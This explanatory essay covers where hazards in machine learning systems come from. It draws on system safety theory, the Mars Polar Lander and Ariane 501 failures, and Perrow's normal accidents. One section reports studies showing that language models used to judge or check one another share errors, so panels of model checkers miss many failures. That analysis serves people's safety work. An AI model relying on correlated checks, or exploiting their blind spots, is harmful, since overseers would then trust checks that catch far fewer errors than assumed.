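# Where hazards in complex machine learning systems come from: component failure, interaction and feedback

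## The claim, its premises and its terms

System safety is a branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in systems of many interacting parts, such as aircraft, chemical plants and hospitals. In the 2020s several researchers began applying it to machine learning (ML), in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's rules. They argue that the worst harms of ML systems seldom come from one broken part. They say harm follows when people, programs and organisations act on misread or late information, or without information they need, even though every part does its job. If the researchers are right, testers often miss the sources of these harms because they mostly examine the model on its own.

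### A case in which nothing breaks

In an invented hospital ward, an ML model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of a sudden decline. The hospital's contract requires the model to flag at least 85 per cent of the patients who went on to decline suddenly in tests on past records, and it flags 88 per cent. The laboratory must return blood results within four hours. The display must show the latest score for every bed. The night nurse must first visit patients who score above 60, then the others as time allows.

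One busy night the laboratory takes three and a half hours to process a blood sample from bed 14, which is within its time limit. Until the result arrives, the model has no new data and the display still shows the evening's score of 35. The nurse sees 35, assumes the patient is stable and spends the time on other beds. By the time the result raises the score to 81, an infection has permanently damaged the patient's kidneys.

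The model, the display, the laboratory and the nurse's role are *components*, parts of a system that someone can specify and test separately. A *component failure* occurs when a component does not meet its specification, and none occurred on this ward. The whole ward, including its staff, software and rules about who gets a visit, is a *sociotechnical system*, which means technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it acts. The damaged kidneys are a *loss*, an outcome that those affected regard as unacceptable. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) let a system's stakeholders decide what counts as a loss. Their examples range from death to a leak of sensitive information. This breadth allows other authors to treat wrongful arrest or unequal treatment as a safety engineer treats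 a crash.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Here the hazard was that a patient whose condition nobody knew went unvisited for hours. On most nights this would have caused no harm. Leveson and Thomas distinguish hazards from losses because designers control only part of what produces a loss. For example, a nuclear plant's engineers can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they cannot control the wind. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts not to name a part when describing a hazard. They treat "brake failure" as a possible cause of a hazard, not as a hazard.

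The nurse is a *controller*, which is any person, program or organisation that acts to keep a process within limits. The managers who set the staffing and the visiting rule are controllers too. The nurse's visits are control actions, and the score on the display is *feedback*, information about the state of the process that comes back to the controller. A controller uses feedback to form a picture of the process, called a process model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2023) equates this model with the controller's beliefs. The nurse's picture of bed 14 was hours old, so the nurse did not make a visit that the patient needed.

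On this account, safety is an *emergent property*, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and depends on how the parts interact. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) gives the example of a valve in a plant. An engineer can test how reliable the valve is, but cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what else is in the plant. Likewise, the display would have done no harm on a ward where a nurse saw every patient each hour.

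By the definition above, the display did not fail, because nobody had asked for it to show the age of a score. A sceptic may object that any competent designer would have included the age, and the remedy may indeed be one extra line on a screen. But an engineer discovers the need for that line only by asking what a nurse will do with an old score while the laboratory is slow, a question that involves three components at once. Leveson and Thomas describe a real accident of this kind, in which a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When car ferries in Washington State carried these cars, the ferries and the devices both worked as intended, but the cars were disabled, the ferries came to a standstill, and tow trucks had to haul the cars ashore.

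### Where the argument comes from

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw, and that such accidents are unavoidable in some complex systems. From 2004 onwards Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, dropped the requirement that something fail and explained accidents by inadequate control. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes in a footnote that parts which have not failed can also interact unsafely. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. For *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues spent two weeks applying Leveson's hazard analysis to the risk scores that many US states use to monitor prescription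 drugs. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) added police face recognition. The most recent paper, *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), draws on Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and other disasters. All four AI papers build on Leveson, and Joshua Kroll is an author of three of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of publications might suggest.

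### The four premises

Put as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safety losses and ethical losses are events of the whole system in use.
2. Reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding them.
3. In complex systems they come about mainly when a controller acts on a wrong picture of the process.
4. ML makes such wrong pictures common, and hard to detect by testing the model alone.

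The conclusion is that engineers should analyse hazards at the level of the system.

Premise 1 is partly true by definition, because a hazard is a state of the system and its description must not name a part. The premise has more substance for ethical losses. In their face-recognition study, Jatho and colleagues found it helpful to separate losses that individuals experience from losses that can be described only for a society. Unequal treatment of two groups is of the second kind, because it cannot be seen in any single decision. The number of errors also depends on how many searches officers run, which the model's test score does not reflect. Jatho and colleagues calculate that if the police ran a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy on each of the roughly 5.4 million adults of New York City, it would misidentify about 5,400 of them.

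Premise 2 comes from Leveson, and Dobbe repeats it almost word for word. Kroll and colleagues call good results on component tests "necessary for responsible design", though not enough to establish safety. Their view is compatible with Premise 2, despite appearing to contradict half of it, if one distinguishes the safety of a system from the care its makers owe. For example, a ward with a mediocre model can be safe if nurses visit every patient hourly, but the hospital would still have been careless if it bought the model without testing it.

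Premise 3 is a claim about frequency, and the literature supports only a weaker version of it. Dobbe quotes Leveson as holding that accidents *often* occur when the controller's process model does not match the process, which falls short of "mainly". Leveson's 2004 classification also includes other causes, such as a correct command that something downstream executes badly. Dobbe also quotes Leveson's stronger claim that nearly all serious software accidents over twenty years stem from flawed requirements, not coding errors. That is a different claim, though an accident can fit both, as on the invented ward, where a gap in the display's requirements gave the nurse a wrong picture. Neither statement is about ML, so premise 3 needs its own evidence.

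The case for premise 4 starts with how developers make ML components. Jatho and colleagues observe that these components have no traditional specification. Their behaviour results from decisions about data and modelling, and organisations then apply them to populations that differ from the ones in the tests. Dobbe adds that training makes unwanted outputs less probable but does not rule any of them out. On the ward, a tester who reran the contract's test would have found nothing wrong, because the test feeds the model past records that contain every blood result and takes no account of how long anyone waited.

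The missing specification also makes the claim hard to test, because whether a part failed depends on what it was specified to do, and nobody has written a full specification for most ML models. If the ward's model is specified to flag 85 per cent of declining patients, a patient missed as one of the permitted 15 per cent has come to harm without any component failure. A defender of the system view can then count nearly every ML accident as a case in which nothing broke. If the model is specified to flag every declining patient, each miss is a component failure, and an opponent can just as easily count it as evidence for the opposing view. A fair test has to settle the parts and their specifications before anyone looks at the accident.

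### The quarrel with model-centred research

Dobbe, the two Jatho papers and Kroll and colleagues all direct the argument at other researchers. Dobbe objects that work on "AI safety" in the style of a well-known 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues focuses on the mathematical set-up (the objective, the type of model, the input data) and neglects how people use the result. In Dobbe's example, predictive policing, researchers can adjust a model until its outputs satisfy a fairness metric, a numerical test of how evenly it treats groups, while officers keep making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police.

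In their 2022 paper, Jatho and colleagues make a similar complaint about evaluation. Developers usually judge a model by a few chosen numbers, such as the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well the model ranks true cases above false ones. When the concern is ethical, they add fairness metrics, which most researchers admit are imperfect stand-ins for the values behind them. Jatho and colleagues also criticize official risk frameworks, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST, because these rest on expert consensus instead of tested methods. The 2023 paper extends Dobbe's line of criticism to a later research agenda by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It also states the complaint in its most useful form: component assessments help, but there is no widely adopted, systematic way to combine them into an argument that the whole system is safe.

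Kroll and colleagues go furthest, listing as inadequate alignment (training a model to behave as its developers want), red teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points), training against malicious inputs, filters that block unsafe outputs, and monitoring that relies on users to catch problems. They argue that many of these are improvements in how well a product functions, mislabeled as safety, and that they shift responsibility to front-line developers and customers. They also dismiss questions about catastrophic risk from AI in general, because they hold that risk arises where components interact in specific, real systems.

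That dismissal does not follow from the four premises. In Leveson's scheme a program can be a controller, and a controller that issues harmful commands contributes to a hazard regardless of how it came to issue them. Research that makes a model less likely to issue such commands removes one cause of losses. Kroll and colleagues do have good grounds for the narrower point that this research does not show that the surrounding system is safe.

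### A weak and a strong reading

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating two claims. The weak claim is that component analysis misses some hazards, and the strong claim is that hazards come from interaction rather than from component failure. In 2022 Jatho and colleagues wrote that Leveson's accident model "explicitly rejects the notion that reducing failures improves safety". This is a version of the strong claim, and it is hard to believe, since many people have died because a part broke. In 2023 they inserted "necessarily" before "improves", which turned the sentence into the weak claim.

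Leveson's model as a whole supports the weak reading, since Leveson and Thomas insist that it covers all causes, including component failures. The strong reading appears in passing remarks. Leveson asserts that most software-related accidents have been interaction accidents, and Kroll and colleagues describe the harms of AI as "inherently produced by the interactions" of people, technology and organisations. Perrow gives the strong reading less support than one might expect, because he allows that unavoidable accidents may be "quite rare" and that most systems avoid the complexity that leads to them.

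Two kinds of evidence would count against the weak reading. The first is an ML system that meets the conditions Leveson and Thomas give for studying parts separately: the parts operate independently and act the same alone as in the whole, there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and an analyst can examine the interactions two at a time and add up the results. Component analysis would be enough for such a system, and a model that sorts an archive of old photographs may come close. The ward does not meet these conditions, because the nurse acts on the score, treatment changes the patient's blood, and the blood changes the next score. The second kind of evidence would be a blind comparison in which analysts using a component method, such as Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (which lists how each part can fail and what follows), found every hazard that analysts of the whole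 system found. Leveson and Thomas report that in all the comparisons made so far, their own method found everything the older ones did and more. They are its chief advocates, so a contrary result from outsiders would carry weight.

The strong reading would be false if, in a fair sample of ML losses, most came from a part that was outside its specification, or if repairing that part alone made the losses stop. But its defenders can redescribe almost any component failure as inadequate control. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed to hold back hot gas, which looks like a clear component failure. Leveson describes the seal as a control that did not adequately enforce a constraint on the release of gas. This description makes sense for a designer because it leads to the question of why NASA chose that seal and kept flying with it. If every broken part is also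 a case of inadequate control, however, no accident could be evidence against the strong reading. Organisational causes raise a similar problem. Dulac and colleagues hold that they play a role in almost all accidents, and if so, finding one in a particular accident does little to decide between the two views.

Under the weak reading, the hospital should keep testing its model and also analyze the ward. Under the strong reading, it should pay for that analysis with money from model testing, which would leave patients worse off if most losses begin with a bad model.

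## Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

Premise 2 is that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding losses. Engineers define reliability as the probability that an item will perform its required function for a given time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from losses. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), a paper on applying systems engineering to healthcare, illustrates the difference with a gun. The gun is both reliable and safe when someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves. It is just as reliable in a crowded shopping mall, but firing it there may kill somebody.

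Leveson concludes that safety depends on context and reliability does not. This is slightly too strong, since a gun that jams in sand is less reliable in the desert. But a gun's reliability depends only on conditions that affect the gun, while its safety also depends on whether people are standing in front of it. Leveson also asserts that most major accidents occur while the system is operating with high reliability. Even if that is true, it proves little, because a reliable system operates reliably nearly all the time, so any accident is likely to happen then.

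A railway signal that turns red whenever its circuit loses power can be unreliable but safe. If damp gets into the cable every week, the trains run late but do not collide. In the invented hospital ward, the display had to show the latest score for every bed. A display that went blank whenever a score was more than an hour old would break that specification, but it would probably have prompted the nurse to visit bed 14.

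The signal does need to be reliable in one respect, turning red when the power fails. It also needs a harmless state to default to. A stopped train is harmless, but a rocket that loses its guidance in flight has no such state.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Special Review Board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), traced the probable cause to software that shut down the descent engines too early. The Board had little doubt about this but could not confirm it, because the lander sent no data during its descent.

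The lander's three legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while it still hung from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to signal contact with the ground, because the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The jolt of unfolding could also trigger a sensor. In ground tests these false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The JPL Special Review Board reconstructed what probably followed:

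1. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. Two "touchdown" readings in a row set a variable for that leg to true, and any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was long enough to do this.
2. The false signal died away, but no line of code set the variable back to false.
3. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked for faulty sensors by testing whether any of them was signalling touchdown at that moment. None was, so all three passed.
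4. The software now had a sensor it classed as healthy, a variable that was true and permission to act on it. It cut the engines, and the lander fell the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

Engineers found the error by luck while testing the next lander, planned for 2001. One of them pressed the touchdown button too early and let go, and the engines later shut down ahead of time. The 2001 team fixed the code with a single line that resets the variable.

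Leveson holds that every component in this accident satisfied its specified requirements. The software met its own specification but broke a system-level requirement that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height that engineers later changed to 40 metres. Engineers left that sentence out when they transferred the other requirements to the software specification, and the software acted on a reading from 1,500 metres. The Board describes the false signals as characteristic of the sensors, which makes them known behaviour rather than a malfunction.

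The project had several chances to catch the mistake. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signals. Two weeks later engineers reviewed the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not present. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. The team corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check that the sensors responded, but did not unfold the legs again. Testers also simulated a sensor that was stuck on, which the software handled correctly, but they never simulated one that gave a brief false signal.

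### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed.

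The software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. It included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could resume the countdown after a late hold without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it because its launch sequence was different, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

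Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The routine calculated a number that grew with this speed, and the number became too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The failed conversion caused an error, and the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered off course, and the force of the air tore it apart.

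The inertial units met their written specification, and the Inquiry Board remarks that their supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of that specification. They had also identified seven variables that could cause a conversion error but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They had reasoned that the other three could not grow too large, and the one that caused the failure never did on Ariane 4. The Board still blamed "specification and design errors" in the units' software, so it did not treat meeting the specification as a defence.

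Testing one component could have prevented this accident. The Board concluded that engineers would have exposed the error by feeding one unit simulated signals from the planned flight. Nobody ran that test, mainly because the specification left out the flight path. In simulations of the whole flight, the engineers replaced the units with software stand-ins, partly because the units had already been qualified on their own.

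### Adding up the parts

Shutting down a unit after an error made sense to designers who expected random hardware faults, because a backup seldom develops the same fault at the same moment. Two standard methods of safety analysis make it easy to reason this way. One of them, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts from the failures of single parts and works up to their effects on the whole system. For Ariane, the entry "inertial unit stops" would lead to "main computer switches to the backup", which sounds minor.

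A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as "the rocket loses guidance", and analysts work back to its causes. If any one of several causes is enough, they join the causes with an OR gate and add the probabilities, provided these are small. If all the causes must occur together, they use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities. Leveson observes that engineers who reason this way mostly try to make parts more reliable or add backups, which appear in the tree as AND gates.

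Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in a million demands:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. The shared cause strikes once in 10,000 demands. Each safeguard also fails on its own 9 times in 10,000, and these separate failures seldom coincide:

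0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) = 0.00010081

The safeguards now fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying their separate failure rates. The shared cause accounts for almost all of these joint failures. The rate would barely change if each safeguard's own faults became ten times rarer, or if a third safeguard were added that depended on the same power supply. As Perrow argued, extra safeguards can even cause accidents. Ariane's two units ran the same software, so a flight path that stopped one was bound to stop the other.

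Analysts can include a shared cause in a fault tree as its own event if they think of it. Experts used a fault tree to identify the Mars lander's hazard before the landing, although Jatho and colleagues cite both space accidents as proof that methods which consider only components and their failures "cannot foresee" losses of this kind. After JPL lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, a team of more than 50 senior experts drew up the tree for the coming landing and included a premature touchdown signal. They stopped worrying about it when Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described the software and its tests to them, but the account of the software was wrong.

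### Models that check one another

Developers of AI systems often use one language model to check another, or let several vote, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. On one data set, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce a third, because each question had three wrong answers. On a larger set, mostly with ten options per question, the figures were 42 per cent against 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

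Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they always err together. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

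The effect on a safety check is easy to work out. If two independent judges each err on 8 per cent of items, both err on 0.64 per cent. With a correlation of 0.56 the figure becomes

(0.08 × 0.08) + (0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 0.048, or 4.8 per cent.

So the second judge misses about 60 per cent of the first judge's errors, whereas an independent judge would miss 8 per cent. The correlation has roughly the same effect as the shared fraction in the two-safeguard example, but the fraction here is more than half rather than a tenth.

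Adding judges helps less and less. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas a simulation of independent voters with the same individual error rates reached about 94 per cent. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, an outcome that independence would produce less than once.

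Kohli sorted the items by how much human annotators disagreed about them and found that the models' shared trouble with hard items explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall on this task. However, some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 annotators as the right answer and deliberately included many disputed items.

Voting has also brought disappointing results in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by 12 models and found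 that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Majority voting brought less than half the improvement expected if failures were independent, and no combination of models beat the best one.

By the calculation above, a second model would still catch about 40 per cent of the first one's errors. Developers can also look for checkers that make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But the smaller models made so many errors that a mixed panel of eleven scored 91.5 per cent, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. In all these tests the models worked from the same text. A checker with separate information, such as when the laboratory received a blood sample, might share fewer errors with the first model, but a developer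 would have to measure that before multiplying any probabilities.

### Is a wrong requirement a broken part?

Both space accidents involved a faulty specification, and a critic may reply that a faulty specification is also a component failure. Someone on the lander project was responsible for carrying every system requirement into the software specification, and missed a sentence. If a human role counts as a component, then a component failed. On this view, the claim that every part worked and the system was still unsafe is true only if the people who write specifications are not counted as parts.

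The critic is right about the lander. The correct rule existed in writing, somebody dropped it, and the software broke it. Ariane is harder to explain this way, because the partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the units' specification. The critic can still say that the partners failed, but only by a standard such as "specify whatever the system will need in order to be safe". Parts that meet such a standard make a safe system by definition, so the critic's position becomes as empty as the one the critic is attacking.

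If we grant the objection anyway, we must give up premise 2's claim that nothing failed, but a claim about methods remains. Testers check a part against the requirements they have, so they can pass it when a requirement is missing, and a backup built to the same requirements has the same gap. Finding the gap requires knowledge from outside the part, such as how the legs behave when they unfold or how fast the new rocket accelerates. This claim would matter little if nearly all dangerous software errors were programmers' slips within one module, because testing each module against its specification would then find most of them.

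*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. It classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed, or because developers misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. About half of the functional faults (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo) were classed as behavioural, which means that the software did the wrong thing, whatever the cause.

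The sample is somewhat biased towards the system view. Engineers usually test modules before combining them, so they had probably fixed many simple coding slips before Lutz's count began. The 209 errors also come from only two spacecraft, and engineers caught them in testing, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such errors cause accidents. Still, wrong requirements and misunderstood interfaces were the main sources of the dangerous errors that surfaced once engineers put the parts together.

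## Normal accidents: complexity, coupling and inevitability

Better testing might have prevented both space accidents. Charles Perrow thought no amount of testing could rule out *normal accidents*, or system accidents, in which small failures combine unexpectedly. He called them normal because he thought they were bound to happen eventually in a certain kind of system, not because they were common.

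### Three Mile Island

Perrow built the theory on the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, while advising the presidential commission that investigated it. In the plant's type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high.

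As Perrow recounts in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the trouble probably began when a faulty valve let water into equipment that treats the plant's water. The relief valve later opened and stuck open, so the reactor lost coolant. Emergency pumps came on to replace the water, but the operators cut them back to about half, and the core ran short. The instruments had given the operators a very different picture of the plant:

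| What the operators saw | What was happening |
|---|---|
| A light indicating that the relief valve was closed | The valve was open. The light showed only which command the valve had been sent. |
| High and rising pressure in the pressurizer, as if the system held too much water | The system was losing water through the open valve. |
| Readings that suggested the core had enough coolant | Water in the core was turning to steam, which made the readings misleading. No instrument measured the water level there directly. |
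| A temperature of 230 degrees | A computer printout, running an hour or so late, gave 285 degrees. |

Engineers had installed the light after the same valve failed once before. Perrow suspects that the operators misread the temperature because a higher figure did not fit what they believed. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off.

The operators cut the pumps because they were afraid of filling the pressurizer completely, which can cause serious damage. Some experts at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, shared this fear. The company's training department said it taught operators not to cut the pumps during a loss of coolant, but these operators did not know they were losing coolant. More than half of the core melted. In an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures and argues that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

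Others put more blame on people. The presidential commission named the operators' actions as the major cause, and a National Academies text blames hard-to-handle machinery, "poorly trained or incompetent operators" and lax regulation. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins questions whether even Perrow's model case fits the theory.

Perrow's claim that nobody could have foreseen the Three Mile Island accident is also open to doubt. In September 1977 a relief valve failed in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there shut off the same pumps. The plant was running at only 9 per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wanted to warn every plant with this equipment, but they still had no clear answer to their memo when the Three Mile Island accident happened.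 An engineer at another utility had also described the sequence in writing.

Perrow replies that warnings stand out only afterwards, and that the regulator was receiving about 2,000 reports of significant events a year. That volume explains how the memo got lost, but it does not make the accident inevitable, because organisations can improve how they sort reports. His better evidence is that Babcock & Wilcox told plants after the accident to keep the pumps running, and a few months later that instruction proved dangerous at another plant. Experts then revised the instruction back towards the old one. Operators could not tell which instruction was safe until they knew which kind of accident they were in.

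### Complexity and coupling

The first of the theory's two dimensions is *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts interact in ways that are unplanned and hard to see or understand at the time. Perrow's encyclopedia entry lists typical signs, including feedback loops, controls that affect one another, parts that share a connection, and indirect information. At Three Mile Island, the operators had to infer the state of the core from other readings. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

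The second dimension is *tight coupling*, which means that a change in one part quickly affects others and there is little slack for recovery. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other firms' designs.

A system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so engineers can understand a failure even when they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. When a system has both properties, its operators do not have enough time to work out what is happening. Perrow adds that the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. Tightly coupled processes are fast and fixed, so they need central command, but only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected interaction.

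The argument that accidents are inevitable rests on the number of possible combinations. Operators testified that Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, and that one or two were likely to be in the wrong position at any time. Two thousand valves make about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three, far too many to examine one by one. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, defends Perrow by arguing that where billions of interactions are possible, some billion-to-one coincidence is almost certain to occur.

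Most combinations are harmless, and a designer can make many more harmless at once, so counting them is not enough. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking.

Perrow held that accidents from component failure are "vastly more frequent" than system accidents, and that they are preventable. He did not count Challenger, Chernobyl or the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as system accidents, because he thought designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Kroll and colleagues, who use Challenger and Chernobyl to argue for a system view of AI, therefore cannot rely on Perrow for those two cases.

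Perrow's theory also differs from Leveson's in treating accidents as combinations of several failures. Three Mile Island, for example, would probably have been a minor event if the relief valve had closed. In Leveson's theory, an accident can happen without any failure, as on the Washington ferries. The difference is smaller than it seems, because Perrow counts faulty designs and procedures as failures too. But an analyst who looks only for combinations of breakdowns in an ML system will miss cases like the ferries.

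### When safeguards cause accidents

Perrow argued that adding a safeguard, the usual response to a failure, also adds a part that can fail and interact with the rest of the system. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

A safeguard can also encourage people to take risks. According to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), the managers who launched Challenger in cold weather were counting on a second seal to hold if the first one failed, but the same cause made both seals fail.

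Dulac and colleagues accept all this but reject Perrow's conclusion that society should not build the most dangerous of these systems. They say he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which they rank among the least effective and most expensive. Designers can instead make changes that often simplify the system, such as replacing a hazardous material, removing unnecessary connections, or shaping plugs so that the wrong ones don't fit together.

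Before the Three Mile Island accident, Babcock & Wilcox had designed its reactors to keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved money but relied heavily on the relief valve. After the accident, the company made the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did, which removed an interaction without adding a device.

But the criticism is not entirely fair to Perrow, whose encyclopedia entry recommends redesigning some systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled. The remaining dispute is over the efficiency that would be lost. Perrow thought owners would seldom give up the efficiency of tight coupling, and he noted that Canada's reactors were reportedly safer than American ones but far less efficient. Dulac and colleagues regard the choice between safety and efficiency as an ordinary trade-off that engineers can inform and society has to make.

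### Organisations with good records

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers denied that complex, tightly coupled systems must have accidents. They studied organisations with good safety records, including two US aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system, and called them *high reliability organisations*. They credited the records to technical expertise, constant learning, a high priority on safety, and front-line workers who are allowed to depart from the rules in a crisis.

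Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited, carefully managed handovers, and aircraft stay far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. They also argue that the systems are not complex in Perrow's sense, since the researchers themselves reported that staff knew "almost everything technical" about their work. They add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate anyway.

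If they are right about the coupling, the good records support Perrow, who also thought that separation rules and narrow routes had loosened the coupling of air traffic control. The records do not show whether good management can make up for tight coupling that a designer cannot remove, which is the most useful question.

### Can the theory be tested?

Perrow's theory becomes circular if a system is classed as loosely coupled because it is safe. He admitted in a footnote that he might have placed some industries on his chart by their accident records, and wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity". The reply about air traffic control avoids the problem, because anyone can check sectors and separation distances without looking at accidents.

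In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins objects that the theory's concepts are ill-defined, that it covers only a very small category of accidents, and that it appears wrong in some crucial respects. Because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, two analysts can place the same plant at different points on the chart, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

Leveson and colleagues compared the chart with accident records. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the corner for complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining is much lower on the chart and has always been dangerous. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Perrow attributes most mining accidents to component failure, and his theory is not meant to predict the total number of deaths. Near misses do not settle the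 matter either, since Leveson and colleagues note that a well-known collection of near misses with nuclear weapons could be evidence of luck or of good defences.

Two attempts at measurement give the theory some support. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes a 2000 study in which Wolf scored oil refineries by their process units, pipes and connections. Complex, tightly coupled refineries had more fires, explosions and accidental releases. But a refinery with a high score also has more equipment that can leak, so we would expect some of this difference even if Perrow were wrong.

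In Sammarco's experiment, 32 people operated two versions of a simulated lighting system, one more complex than the other. They found the complex version harder to predict, observe and use. The result supports one step in Perrow's argument, that complexity confuses operators, but the experiment did not measure accidents.

Downer answers Hopkins by narrowing the claim. He argues that few critics deny that normal accidents exist, and that a theory of a small category of accidents is not defective for leaving out the rest. He treats the normal accident as an ideal type, a pure case that real accidents resemble to varying degrees, so disputes about a particular accident do not refute the concept. This preserves the concept but makes it much less useful for prediction, because an engineer cannot work out from an ideal type how likely a given plant is to have an accident.

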